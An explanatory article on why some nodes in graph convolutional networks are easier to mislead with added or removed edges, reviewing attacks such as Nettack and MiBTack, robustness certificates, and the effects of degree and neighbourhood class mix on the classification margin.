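# Structural vulnerability in graph convolutional networks: why some nodes are easier to attack than others

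## Graph convolutional networks and attacks on their edges

A graph convolutional network (GCN) is a neural network that classifies the nodes of a graph using the features of each node and the edges between nodes. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the version that most research on attacks starts from. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, surveys twelve fields that use the wider family of graph neural networks, including fraud detection. Fraudsters have a reason to tamper with the graph. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, give the example of credit scoring, where a fraudster can fake connections to customers with good credit to evade the model.

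Most experiments use citation networks. In the Cora dataset, each node is a machine-learning paper, each edge is a citation, and the features record which of 1,433 words occur in the paper. Each paper's class is its topic, one of seven. The task, node classification, is to predict every paper's topic when only a few papers are labelled. Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labelled papers per topic, or 140 of the 2,708 papers. The training graph also includes the other papers, with their words and citations but without their topics.

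Citations help because papers tend to cite papers on their own topic. The tendency of edges to join nodes of the same class is called homophily, and the opposite tendency is heterophily. *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a local measure of homophily called purity, which is the share of nodes within two steps of a given node that have the same class as that node. One can calculate purity from the true classes or from the model's predicted classes, and the two values differ wherever the model errs.

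On Cora, Kipf and Welling's network classified 81.5% of the test papers correctly, while a plain neural network with the same features and no edges reached 55.1%. The edges account for this 26-point difference, but they also let an attacker influence the prediction, because anyone who can choose some of a paper's neighbours controls part of the evidence used to classify it.

### How a GCN combines neighbours

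Write $\mathcal{N}_v$ for the closed neighbourhood of a node $v$, that is, $v$ together with its direct neighbours. Its size $|\mathcal{N}_v|$ is the degree of $v$ (its number of edges) plus one. The extra one is there because a GCN adds a self-loop to every node, an edge from the node to itself, so that its own features count as well. Each layer begins with an aggregation step, which combines the closed neighbourhood into one vector:

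$$a_v=\sum_{u\in\mathcal{N}_v}\frac{1}{\sqrt{|\mathcal{N}_u|\,|\mathcal{N}_v|}}\;h_u$$

Here $h_u$ is the current vector of node $u$, which at the start is just its features. The layer then multiplies $a_v$ by a matrix of trained weights. Between the two layers of the standard model comes a function called ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and at the end comes a softmax, which turns the scores for the classes into probabilities. For all nodes at once:

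$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\hat{A}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\hat{A}XW^{(0)}\right)W^{(1)}\right)$$

The matrix $X$ holds the features, $\hat{A}$ holds the weights $1/\sqrt{|\mathcal{N}_u||\mathcal{N}_v|}$ (with zeros where there is no edge), and $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ are the trained matrices. The entry $Z_{vc}$ is the probability that node $v$ belongs to class $c$.

A paper with three neighbours has a closed neighbourhood of size four, so its own features enter the sum with weight 1/4. A neighbour with three edges also gets 1/4, while a much-cited neighbour with 63 edges gets $1/\sqrt{64\cdot 4}$, or 1/16. The numbers in $\hat{A}$ depend only on the edges. Training does not adjust them, and they do not depend on whether the neighbour is related to the paper's subject, so a fake citation to an unrelated paper gets its weight by the same formula as a real one.

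After the first layer, the vector of each node is a mixture of its own features and those of its neighbours. The second layer mixes these mixtures, and that brings in features from two steps away. If one leaves out the ReLU, the total weight with which the features of $u$ reach $v$ is

$$[\hat{A}^2]_{vu}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{|\mathcal{N}_v|\,|\mathcal{N}_u|}}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{N}_v\cap\mathcal{N}_u}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}_k|}$$

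The sum runs over the nodes that lie in both closed neighbourhoods. Two nodes three steps apart have no such node in common, so the weight is zero. Since $|\mathcal{N}_u|$ appears in the formula, adding an edge between a node $u$ two steps away and a node further out does shift the prediction a little by shrinking the weight of $u$, but the further node's features have no effect. A deeper network reaches further, but Kipf and Welling got their best results on these datasets with two or three layers, and most of the attack literature uses two.

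### What the attacker may change

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) was the first study of adversarial attacks on graphs whose nodes have features. The attacker picks a target node and tries to change its predicted class. A structural attack does this by adding or removing edges, or by inserting new nodes, without changing the features of existing nodes. The budget is the number of changes the attacker may make, and adding or removing one edge counts as one change.

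A direct attack changes edges at the target node, while an indirect attack, which Zügner and colleagues call an influencer attack, makes changes only elsewhere in the graph. Direct attacks are much stronger. With a budget of the target's degree plus two, and with feature changes also allowed, Zügner and colleagues' direct attack cut the share of correctly classified targets from 90% to 1% on Cora-ML, a variant of Cora with 2,810 papers. Their indirect attack, which went through five neighbours of the target, left 67% correct. Attaching random papers from other classes to the target was more effective than the indirect attack, leaving 61% correct.

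Attacks also differ in when the attacker changes the graph. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes it after the model has been trained, so the trained matrices stay the same. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes it before training. Zügner and colleagues consider poisoning more realistic for node classification, because the nodes to be classified are already in the graph on which the model trains. They also consider it harder, because the changes must still work after training on the altered graph has produced different matrices.

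However, poisoning was slightly more effective in a large recent benchmark, *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026). With a budget of one, Zügner and colleagues' attack misled a GCN on 29.6% of targets by evasion and 33.5% by poisoning on Cora, and on 28.1% and 36.4% respectively on Citeseer, another citation network. Retraining alone may explain part of that gap, since a node close to the boundary between two classes can change sides whenever a model is retrained.

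Attackers also differ in what they know. In Jin and colleagues' scheme, a white-box attacker knows everything, including the trained matrices. A gray-box attacker lacks the trained model but has the training data and labels, and can use them to train a surrogate model for planning the attack. A black-box attacker has neither the trained matrices nor the training labels, but can see the graph and the features and can query the model.

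### Margin, and how Nettack lowers it

The classification margin of a node is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. It is positive when the model classifies the node correctly, and an attack succeeds once it pushes the margin below zero. Studies use different scores. Zügner and colleagues report the difference between the two probabilities, whereas *Topological Effects on Attacks Against Vertex Classification* (Miller, Çamurcu and colleagues, 2020) uses the logarithm of their ratio. If a node has probability 0.6 for the correct class and 0.3 for the runner-up, its margin is 0.3 as a difference and about 0.69 as a log ratio. The two margins always have the same sign, but their sizes can't be compared between papers that use different definitions.

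Nettack, the attack by Zügner and colleagues, is still a standard baseline. Its surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU, so the class scores of the target $v$ are row $v$ of $\hat{A}^2XW$, where $W$ is a single trained matrix. With $W$ fixed, an edge change affects these scores only through row $v$ of $\hat{A}^2$, and each entry of that row can be updated in constant time. Nettack can therefore compute the target's exact margin on the surrogate after each permitted edge change. It makes the change that leaves the margin lowest, then repeats the search on the altered graph until the budget is used up. It excludes any change that would noticeably distort the graph's degree distribution. The full version also scores feature changes in the same way and, at each step, makes whichever kind of change lowers the margin more. The altered graph is then given to the real GCN, which was not used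 in the search.

A greedy search on a surrogate model can fall short of the best possible attack for two reasons. The surrogate is not the real model, so the edge that most affects the surrogate may not be the one that most affects the real model. The search also never undoes a step, so it can miss a pair of edges that have little effect separately but a large effect together.

### Three measures of a node's vulnerability

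The most common measure is the success rate at a fixed budget, which is the share of target nodes whose predicted class an attack changes when it can alter a set number of edges, such as one. It is easy to compute but fairly hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN on Cora and tried every possible single-edge change at each node. For 79.6% of the nodes, at least one such change altered the node's predicted class. On Citeseer, the figure was 84.7%. Ngo and colleagues, also using a budget of one edge on Cora, found that six published attacks misled a GCN on only 26% to 32% of targets.

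Both results can be right, because the studies used different attacks and different targets. Chen and colleagues searched exhaustively against the trained model itself, while the benchmark's attacks were planned on surrogate models. Ngo and colleagues targeted 50 correctly classified nodes per run, including ten with the highest degrees in the test set and ten with the highest margins. Both kinds of node tend to be harder to attack. The usual method, introduced by Zügner and colleagues, selects ten nodes with the highest margins, ten with the lowest and twenty at random. Ngo and colleagues object that this includes too few high-degree nodes and makes the attack look more effective than it is. Neither study separates the effect of the search from the effect of the targets, so one can infer little about the nodes from a success rate without knowing which attack produced it and how the researchers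 chose the targets.

The minimum budget is closer to a property of the node. It is the smallest number of changes that alters the prediction for that node, given a model and a list of permitted changes. Finding it exactly requires ruling out every smaller set of changes, and the number of possible sets grows quickly with their size. A target node in Cora could gain or lose an edge with any of 2,707 other nodes, so there are 2,707 possible direct attacks with one change, about 3.7 million with two and about 3.3 billion with three, not counting indirect attacks.

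Researchers therefore usually run an attack and record when it succeeds. Miller and colleagues made up to 50 changes against each of 40 targets and recorded how many changes it took for a given fraction of the targets to have a margin of zero or less. If 50 changes were not enough, they recorded 51, so a value of 51 means "more than 50".

The number of edges that an attack such as Nettack changes to alter a node's predicted class is an upper bound on the minimum budget. If Nettack succeeds by changing five edges, the minimum is at most five, but there may be a set of three that it missed. If Nettack fails with five, the minimum could still be five or fewer, because a better attack might have succeeded.

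A robustness certificate complements attacks by proving that no allowed change within a budget alters the prediction for a node. In *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019) use the worst-case margin, the lowest margin the node would have on any graph the attacker could produce. If it is positive, no attack within the budget succeeds. They can compute this margin exactly when the only limit is on the number of changes at each node. A limit on the total number of changes makes the problem much harder, so in that case they compute a lower bound on the margin. A positive bound proves that the node is safe, but the node may still be safe if the bound is negative.

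Their method covers models that spread class scores by a random walk over the graph, which excludes the two-layer GCN. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, similarly bound the worst-case margin for GCNs, but against changes to features rather than edges.

A certificate for two changes shows that the minimum budget is at least three. If an attack on the same node succeeds with five changes, the minimum is three, four or five. The two results can be combined only when they refer to the same trained model and permitted changes, so a certificate for a fixed model does not cover poisoning attacks.

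### The datasets that recur

Nearly every study uses the same three citation networks, all of which Ngo and colleagues class as homophilous. The accuracies in the table are from Kipf and Welling, and the mean degree is twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes.

| | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers (nodes) | 2,708 | 3,327 | 19,717 |
| Citations (edges) | 5,429 | 4,732 | 44,338 |
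| Topics (classes) | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Features per paper | 1,433 | 3,703 | 500 |
| Labelled papers for training | 140 | 120 | 60 |
| GCN accuracy | 81.5% | 70.3% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy without edges | 55.1% | 46.5% | 71.4% |
| Mean degree | 4.0 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

Attack studies often change the set-up slightly. Zügner et al., Chen et al. and Ngo et al. all train on 10% of the nodes, which on Cora is nearly twice as many labels as Kipf and Welling used. The first two groups also keep only the largest connected component, the biggest piece of the graph in which every node can reach every other. This leaves Chen et al. with 2,485 papers from Cora and 2,100 from Citeseer.

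The last row of the table matters most for attacks. A mean of three or four neighbours is small, and it probably overstates the typical case. Zügner and colleagues note that degrees in real networks often roughly follow a power law, where many nodes have one or two edges and a few have very many. So for most papers in these datasets, one added citation is a sizeable part of what the first layer adds up.

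## Why nodes with few neighbours are easier to mislead

When an attacker adds an edge to a target node, the GCN's aggregation step includes the new neighbour's features in the sum and shrinks all the existing weights, because the target's closed neighbourhood has grown by one node. Both changes are bigger when the target has few neighbours.

Let $n=|\mathcal{N}_v|$ be the size of the target's closed neighbourhood before the attack, so that its degree is $n-1$. An existing neighbour $u$ has weight $1/\sqrt{|\mathcal{N}_u|\,n}$. Adding an edge to the target increases $n$ to $n+1$, which multiplies this weight by $\sqrt{n/(n+1)}$. The target's weight on its own features falls from $1/n$ to $1/(n+1)$. The new neighbour $x$ has weight $1/\sqrt{|\mathcal{N}_x|\,(n+1)}$, where $|\mathcal{N}_x|$ includes the new edge. If the target has two neighbours, $n=3$ and each old neighbour loses 13% of its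 weight. If it has 12 neighbours, $n=13$ and each loses less than 4%.

### A worked example with 2 and 12 neighbours

In one example, a GCN has one layer and each node's feature is a single number. A positive total at the target means the correct class, and a negative total means another class. The target and its $d$ neighbours all have feature +1, and each neighbour has a closed neighbourhood of four nodes. The attacker connects the target to nodes with feature −1, each of which has a closed neighbourhood of three nodes after the new edge is added.

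Before the attack, the totals for $d=2$ and $d=12$ are

$$\frac{1}{3}+\frac{2}{\sqrt{4\cdot 3}}=0.33+0.58=0.91$$

$$\frac{1}{13}+\frac{12}{\sqrt{4\cdot 13}}=0.08+1.66=1.74$$

The first term is the target's own feature and the second is the sum over its neighbours. After one added edge, the closed neighbourhoods have sizes 4 and 14, and the totals become

$$\frac{1}{4}+\frac{2}{\sqrt{4\cdot 4}}-\frac{1}{\sqrt{3\cdot 4}}=0.25+0.50-0.29=0.46$$

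$$\frac{1}{14}+\frac{12}{\sqrt{4\cdot 14}}-\frac{1}{\sqrt{3\cdot 14}}=0.07+1.60-0.15=1.52$$

The first edge contributes −0.29 at the target with two neighbours and −0.15 at the target with 12. The totals fall by more, 0.45 and 0.22 respectively, because the old weights also shrink. That single edge removes half of the first target's total and about an eighth of the second's.

With $k$ added edges the closed neighbourhood has size $m=d+1+k$, and the total is

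$$S(k)=\frac{1}{m}+\frac{d}{2\sqrt{m}}-\frac{k}{\sqrt{3m}}$$

| Added edges | Total with 2 neighbours | Total with 12 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.74 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1.32 |
| 3 | −0.13 | 1.13 |
| 10 | −1.25 | 0.09 |
| 11 | −1.36 | −0.03 |

The sign changes after three added edges at the first target and after 11 at the second. To see where these numbers come from, multiply $S(k)$ by $\sqrt{m}$, which leaves its sign alone. The total is negative when

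$$k>\frac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\,d+\frac{\sqrt{3}}{\sqrt{m}}$$

The second term is small, so the attacker needs roughly 0.87 added edges for each neighbour the target already has. The figure is slightly below one because the old neighbours and the added nodes contribute to the sum with opposite signs, and each added node weighs a little more (its closed neighbourhood is smaller). Despite the square roots in the GCN weights, the number of edges needed grows roughly in proportion to the degree $d$. It is about the starting total divided by the contribution of one added edge, and the total grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$ while the contribution shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{d}$.

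A second layer makes the weight of an added node fall faster with the target's degree. Without the ReLU, and if the target and the added node have no neighbours in common, the added node's features reach the target with weight

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3\cdot 4}}\left(\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{3}\right)=0.17$$

when the target had two neighbours. For the target that had 12, one replaces the 4 by 14 and gets 0.06. The ratio between the two targets is 2.7, compared with 1.9 in one layer. The new edge also brings in the features of the added node's other neighbours, which one layer would not reach.

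The example favours the target because all its neighbours agree and the attacker's nodes are no more extreme than the honest ones. A real attacker can search the whole graph for a node with unusually strong evidence for the wrong class. In the example, a single added node would be enough to mislead the target with two neighbours if it carried about −2.6 instead of −1. For the target with 12 neighbours, it would have to carry about −10.9.

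### Trying every single edge

Most real nodes do not survive the first added edge, although by the arithmetic above even a target with one neighbour should. Chen and colleagues tried every direct change of one edge at every node, with the trained matrices held fixed. A node in their version of Cora can gain or lose an edge with any of 2,484 others, so the search covers about 6.2 million combinations of target and edge. Because the search is exhaustive, a node that survives it has a minimum budget of at least two direct changes on that trained model.

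| Share of nodes whose predicted class changes | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| Adding one edge | 79.57% | 84.66% |
| Removing one edge | 14.26% | 13.77% |
| Either | 79.57% | 84.66% |

Adding an edge is far more effective than removing one. The last row equals the first, so every node that could be successfully attacked by removing an edge could also be successfully attacked by adding one.

The worked example shows why removal is weak. Removing one of the target's two neighbours lowers the total from 0.91 to 0.85, and removing both raises it to 1, because the target's own feature then has all the weight. No removal can make the total negative, because everything that remains is positive. In this simple setting, removal can work only if the remaining features already point to another class. For example, a paper's words might suggest the wrong topic while its one relevant citation keeps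 the prediction right. Addition doesn't require this, because the attacker can add a neighbour whose features point to another class, chosen from nearly the whole graph.

The percentages count every node whose predicted class changed, including nodes that the GCN had already misclassified. This matters most on Citeseer, where the same authors' GCN classifies only about 71% of test papers correctly, so some of the successful attacks may have corrected a mistake. On Cora, even if every misclassified node changed class, more than three quarters of the correctly classified nodes must also have changed class to reach the reported total.

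Chen and colleagues write that single edges succeed even though most nodes have high degree and purity. The claim about degree is hard to accept, because their Cora graph has 5,069 edges for 2,485 nodes and their Citeseer graph has 3,668 for 2,100, which gives mean degrees of about 4.1 and 3.5. Most nodes therefore have few neighbours, and the arithmetic implies that they should be easy targets. The paper also plots degree and purity only for the nodes that were successfully attacked, so the plot doesn't show how the success rate changes with degree.

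The plot does show that a high degree is no guarantee. On Cora, one node fell to a single edge although it had degree 12 and purity 1, meaning that every node within two steps had its class. (The degree may be 11 in the terms used here, since the paper counts the self-loop in at least one other place. It also doesn't specify whether purity uses the true or the predicted classes.)

Purity only counts classes, and two papers on the same topic can differ a lot in how clearly their words show it. If the twelve neighbours each gave weak evidence, one strong outsider could reverse their total, and the attacker had over two thousand outsiders to try. This is a guess about this node, but the formula allows it. A GCN adds up its inputs without limiting any of them, so its breakdown point (the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can push the result arbitrarily far) amounts to one bad neighbour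 at any degree. A larger neighbourhood only means that the bad neighbour must be stronger.

Nodes with few neighbours tend to be easier to mislead than nodes with many. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, attacks misled undefended networks on only 5% to 28% of the high-degree targets.

### Estimating a minimum budget for each node

Changing only one edge doesn't show whether misleading a node would take two changes or twenty. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduces MiBTack, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest number of edge changes needed for each target separately. It changes only edges at the target itself.

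MiBTack keeps a score between 0 and 1 for every node except the target. The score represents adding an edge between that node and the target if there is none, or removing the edge if there is one. Intermediate values have no meaning in a real graph, but they allow the attack to use gradients. Each round starts from a current budget of $b$ edges and has three steps.

1. MiBTack computes how the target's margin (here a difference of probabilities) responds to each score, and moves the scores in the direction that lowers the margin.
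2. It subtracts the $(b+1)$-th largest score from all of them and sets negative results to zero. At most $b$ scores remain above zero.
3. It rounds the remaining scores up to 1, makes those edge changes and runs the GCN. If the GCN now misclassifies the target, the budget goes down by at least one edge for the next round. If not, the budget goes up by at least one.

The budget moves up and down around the point where the prediction changes. After it first crosses that point, the steps get smaller, and the search ends after a set number of further rounds. Before the search, MiBTack tries one step towards every wrong class. It then starts with the one that lowers the margin most, because the class with the second-highest probability is not always the one that takes the fewest edges to reach.

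Nettack and other greedy attacks can be adapted to the same purpose by letting them add changes until the target is misclassified. Unlike them, MiBTack can later drop an edge change that looked useful early on. Zhang and colleagues attacked 250 random test nodes in each graph and counted the total edge changes. For a GCN on Cora, MiBTack misled all 250 nodes with 330 changes. When they replaced its search with a greedy one and left everything else unchanged, it took 385.

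The totals average 1.3 edges per target on Cora, 1.4 on PubMed and 1.8 on Citeseer. These averages fit well with the finding that a single edge is enough for about four nodes in five. On Polblogs, a much denser network of political blogs, the average is 7.8. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher average to density, which fits the arithmetic, although blogs and scientific papers also differ in other ways.

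They treat the resulting number as the node's robustness, but as with Nettack, it is only an upper bound on the minimum budget. On Citeseer, one of the greedy attacks used 438 edges in total and MiBTack used 444, so MiBTack sometimes misses a smaller set of edges.

Zhang and colleagues estimated the budget for every target, then fitted a straight line through budget against degree on Cora and Citeseer. The slope is positive, so nodes with more neighbours tend to need more edge changes. They also point out a large group of nodes below the line, which were misled with fewer changes than half their number of neighbours. In the worked example, where the evidence from all the neighbours is consistent, the attacker needed about 0.87 edges per neighbour. Nodes that need less than half an edge per neighbour must have neighbours whose evidence is conflicting or weak, or the added neighbours must provide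 much stronger evidence than the original ones. Degree helps predict how many changes an attack will need, but the number can differ a lot between two nodes of the same degree.

They also used these estimates to compare robustness with accuracy and confidence (the probability that the GCN gives to its predicted class). They ranked the nodes by estimated budget, split them into ten groups of equal size and computed the average confidence and the accuracy in each. Both rise with the budget. The GCN is overconfident in the least robust groups, where its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident in the more robust ones.

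There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, Zhang and colleagues define robustness as the number of changes needed to make the GCN misclassify a node, so a node that it already misclassifies needs none. Such nodes would automatically fall into the lowest groups, and accuracy would rise with robustness even if the two were otherwise unrelated. Second, the ranking is coarse. The number of changes is always a whole number, and when the average is 1.3 or 1.8, many nodes must tie, so the borders between neighbouring groups are partly arbitrary. The broad pattern of overconfidence among the least robust nodes may well hold despite both problems, but the precise turning point between over- and underconfidence deserves little weight.

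### Low-degree nodes are harder to classify even without an attack

A low-degree node can be vulnerable for two reasons that are easy to confuse. One added edge changes its representation a lot, as the worked example shows. The node may also have been close to misclassified, or already misclassified, before the attack.

Good evidence from unattacked graphs supports the second reason. In *Investigating and Mitigating Degree-Related Biases in Graph Convolutional Networks*, Tang, Yao and colleagues (2020) trained GCNs, following Kipf and Welling, on Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and a Reddit graph, and plotted error rate against degree. Among low-degree nodes, the error rate drops markedly with each additional neighbour. Hu, Bo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Degree Bias Adaptively with Hard-to-Learn Nodes in Graph Contrastive Learning*, also report lower performance for low-degree nodes on Cora.

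The usual explanation is that when a node has few neighbours, they provide too little evidence to classify it, and that evidence is often misleading. Hu and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the occupations of people in a network. If a conductor's only two neighbours are music producers, the model is likely to classify the conductor as a producer.

Even without an attacker, having few neighbours can make a node much easier to misclassify. Suppose each neighbour independently points to the correct class with probability 0.8 and to one particular wrong class otherwise, and the model goes with the majority. With one neighbour, nothing offsets a misleading signal, so the model is wrong 20% of the time. With three, at least two must be misleading, which happens about 10% of the time. With 11, the error rate is about 1%, because the correct neighbours almost always outnumber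 the misleading ones.

Subramonian, Kang and Sun (2024), in *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias*, give a more general version. Let $D$ be the model's score for the correct class minus its score for some wrong class, which varies because the nodes' features vary. If $D$ is positive on average, the probability that the wrong class gets the higher score satisfies

$$P(\text{error})\le\frac{1}{1+R},\qquad R=\frac{(\text{mean of }D)^2}{\text{variance of }D}$$

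In the majority example, each neighbour adds +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2, so its contribution has mean 0.6 and variance 0.64. With $d$ neighbours, the sum has mean $0.6d$ and variance $0.64d$, which gives $R\approx 0.56d$. The bound on the error rate is then 64% for one neighbour, 37% for three and 14% for 11. These bounds are far above the actual error rates, but they also fall as the number of neighbours grows.

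The GCN's square roots make its output larger than a plain average over the neighbours by a factor of roughly the square root of the node's degree. Subramonian and colleagues point out that low-degree nodes therefore tend to lie closer to the boundary between classes. However, the formula shows that this scaling does not cause the GCN to misclassify them, because it multiplies the mean and the spread of $D$ by the same factor and leaves $R$ unchanged. The errors come from having few and less varied neighbours, so one would expect them in other kinds of network as well. Consistent with this, *Mitigating Degree Bias in Graph Representation Learning with Learnable Structural Augmentation* (Hoang, Jeon and Lee, 2025) shows higher error rates for low-degree nodes in a graph transformer, which combines nodes by learned attention weights instead of the GCN's fixed ones.

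Subramonian and colleagues say they prove that high-degree nodes tend to have a lower probability of misclassification. This slightly overstates their theorem, which gives only an upper limit on the error rate, so a node with a high limit may still have a low error rate. They acknowledge that deriving a matching lower limit would require further assumptions. Their analysis also leaves out the ReLU. The claim therefore depends partly on their experiments, which support it on six of eight datasets.

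The two exceptions, Chameleon and Squirrel, are heterophilous networks, where edges often join nodes of different classes. High-degree nodes have no clear advantage in these networks, because more neighbours help only if they indicate the right class on balance. In the majority example, if each neighbour were right only half the time, a majority of 11 would be no more accurate than a single neighbour.

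Training may add to the disadvantage of low-degree nodes. Tang and colleagues found that high-degree nodes are much more likely to have a labelled neighbour, and so contribute to training more often. Subramonian and colleagues show that the square root of a node's degree limits how much each training step of a GCN can change the loss on that node, so a GCN may learn low-degree nodes more slowly. But with enough steps, their networks came close to the highest possible training accuracy, often near 100%. Slow learning is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap in a fully trained model.

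In the worked example, the target with 12 neighbours started at 1.74 and the target with two started at 0.91. If the larger target and its neighbours carry 0.52 instead of 1, it also starts at 0.91, so the remaining difference comes from the effect of each edge. Its sign then changes after six added edges instead of 11, which is still twice the three edges that the smaller target takes. In this example, the better start and the weaker effect of each edge each account for a factor of about two.

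There is no reason to expect such an even split for real nodes, and the attack results above can't establish one. Chen and colleagues count changed predictions over all nodes, including those that were nearly wrong before the attack, and the regression by Zhang and colleagues uses only degree. Ngo and colleagues attack only correctly classified nodes, but a node with two neighbours may still be correct by a narrow margin. Measuring the effect of degree alone would require comparing nodes that start with the same margin but have different numbers of neighbours.

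## Classification margin and the mix of classes around a node

Nodes with the same number of neighbours can start with very different margins, often because some have neighbours from several classes. Mixed neighbours tend to produce a small margin because a GCN adds up the neighbours' features, and features that point to different classes partly cancel. A node can therefore be near a class boundary in the model's output, meaning its margin is small, or in the graph, meaning it has neighbours of several classes and so a low purity.

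### Six neighbours that agree and six that do not

The one-layer example shows how much this matters. The set-up is as before, except that the target now has six neighbours. If all six carry +1, or if four carry +1 and two belong to another class and carry −1, the totals are

$$\frac{1}{7}+\frac{6}{\sqrt{4\cdot 7}}=0.14+1.13=1.28$$

$$\frac{1}{7}+\frac{4-2}{\sqrt{4\cdot 7}}=0.14+0.38=0.52$$

The table follows both targets as the attacker adds edges, next to the earlier target with two neighbours of its own class.

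| Added edges | Six own-class neighbours | Four own-class, two other | Two own-class neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.28 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| 5 | 0.12 | −0.46 | −0.54 |
| 6 | −0.05 | −0.61 | −0.71 |

The target with six agreeing neighbours falls after six added edges. The mixed target falls after three, as many as the target with only two neighbours. With $a$ neighbours of the target's own class and $b$ of the other, the total turns negative when

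$$k>\frac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\,(a-b)+\frac{\sqrt{3}}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $m$ is again the size of the closed neighbourhood after the attack. Apart from the small last term, only the difference $a-b$ matters, and it is two for both of the targets that fall after three edges. Swapping one own-class neighbour for one of the other class lowers the difference by two and saves the attacker about 1.7 edges.

Comparing margins between nodes of different degrees can also be misleading. The mixed target starts at 0.52 and the target with two neighbours at 0.91, yet both withstand two added edges, because the mixed target has more neighbours and each added edge does less damage to it.

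Removing neighbours also helps the attacker when the target's neighbours belong to a mix of classes. If all the neighbours shared the target's class, no removal could turn the total negative. At the mixed target, removing three of the four own-class neighbours lowers the total to zero, and removing the fourth lowers it to −0.24.

With more than two classes, the margin also depends on how the neighbours from other classes are divided, because it compares the correct class with the highest-scoring other class. If the two neighbours from other classes belong to different classes, each adds to the score of a different class, and the margin is larger than if both belong to the same one, even though purity is the same in both cases.

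### The margin as a function of the class mix

Loveland, Heimann and colleagues (2023), in *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks*, derive the same relationship for a trained network. Their simplified model has two classes and one layer, and it adds up the features in the closed neighbourhood without the GCN's square roots. All nodes of a class have the same features. Every training node has $d$ neighbours, of which a share $h$ belong to its own class, and training gives these nodes a margin of 1. If a test node also has $d$ neighbours but a share $h_t$ of them belong to its class, their theorem can be rearranged to give

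$$\text{margin}=\frac{1+d\,(2h_t-1)}{1+d\,(2h-1)}$$

The term $d(2h_t-1)$ is the number of neighbours in the node's own class minus the number in other classes, the same difference as in the example. The 1 added to it is the node's own contribution. With $d=6$ and $h=0.8$, the margin is 1.52 for a node with six own-class neighbours, 0.65 with four and 0.22 with three. With two it is −0.22, so the network misclassifies the node even without an attack.

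The formula leaves out differences between nodes of the same class, so it cannot account for a pure node whose margin is small because its neighbours give only weak evidence.

One experiment seems to contradict the idea that mixing makes a GCN easier to attack. In *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) generated graphs in which 0% to 10% of each node's edges led to other communities. In most of their tests, GCN accuracy under attack was highest at 6%. They conclude that training on very regular graphs harms robustness and that some irregularity helps.

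This result deserves little weight. Even without an attack, accuracy was lower on the perfectly separated graph (about 72%) than at 6% mixing (76%). The Nettack results are also hard to believe. At 6% mixing, accuracy was 61% when Nettack made two changes per target and 93% when it made four, but a larger budget should not make an attack so much weaker. The experiment also compares whole graphs, so even a sound result would not show that mixed nodes are safer than pure nodes in the same graph.

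### Certificates against changes to features

Zügner and Günnemann's certificates against feature changes, in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, give better evidence on purity. The attacker can add or delete words in the target paper and in any paper within two steps of it. The attacker can make at most $Q$ changes in total and can change at most 1% of the vocabulary in any one paper, or about 29 words on Cora-ML.

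The worst-case margin is hard to compute because the changes are discrete, which creates very many possible combinations, and because the ReLU makes the relation between features and scores nonlinear. Their method solves an easier problem whose answer is never higher than the true worst-case margin.

For each hidden unit near the target, the method computes the lowest and highest input that the permitted changes could produce. If both are positive, the ReLU returns the input unchanged, and if both are negative, it returns zero, so neither case needs an approximation. If the range includes zero, the method allows the output to take any value in a triangle around the true ReLU curve. For example, if the input can lie between −1 and 3 and is currently 1, the true output is 1, but the approximation allows anything from 1 to 1.5. This gives the attacker more freedom than a real attacker has, so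 the resulting margin can be too low but never too high.

They also allow fractional changes to words, which makes the whole problem a linear programme. This does not change the optimal value, because they prove that some optimal solution changes only whole words. Finally, they use the dual of the linear programme, a related maximisation problem in which every permitted solution gives a lower bound on the margin, so even a quick guess at a solution can yield a valid certificate.

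If the bound is zero or negative against any other class, the method constructs a set of changes and runs the real GCN on the result. If the prediction changes, the node is proven vulnerable. Otherwise it remains undecided, as did at most 30% of nodes at any budget on the three datasets tested.

The table shows the results for ordinary training and for a training method that uses the certificates.

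| | Citeseer | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified at 12 changes, ordinary training | 17% | 54% | 15% |
| Certified at 12 changes, robust training | 76% | 91% | 63% |
| Accuracy on unlabelled nodes, ordinary training | 67% | 83% | 86% |
| Accuracy on unlabelled nodes, robust training | 68% | 83% | 86% |

With 12 changes allowed, about a quarter of the nodes on Cora-ML and two thirds on Citeseer were provably vulnerable after ordinary training. The robust method penalises the GCN whenever the bound on a node's worst-case margin falls below a set value, which is higher for labelled nodes than for unlabelled ones. It raised the share of certified nodes on Cora-ML from 54% to 91% without changing the graph's structure. A node's margin therefore depends heavily on the trained weight matrices as well as on the structure around it.

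#### Purity and degree under feature changes

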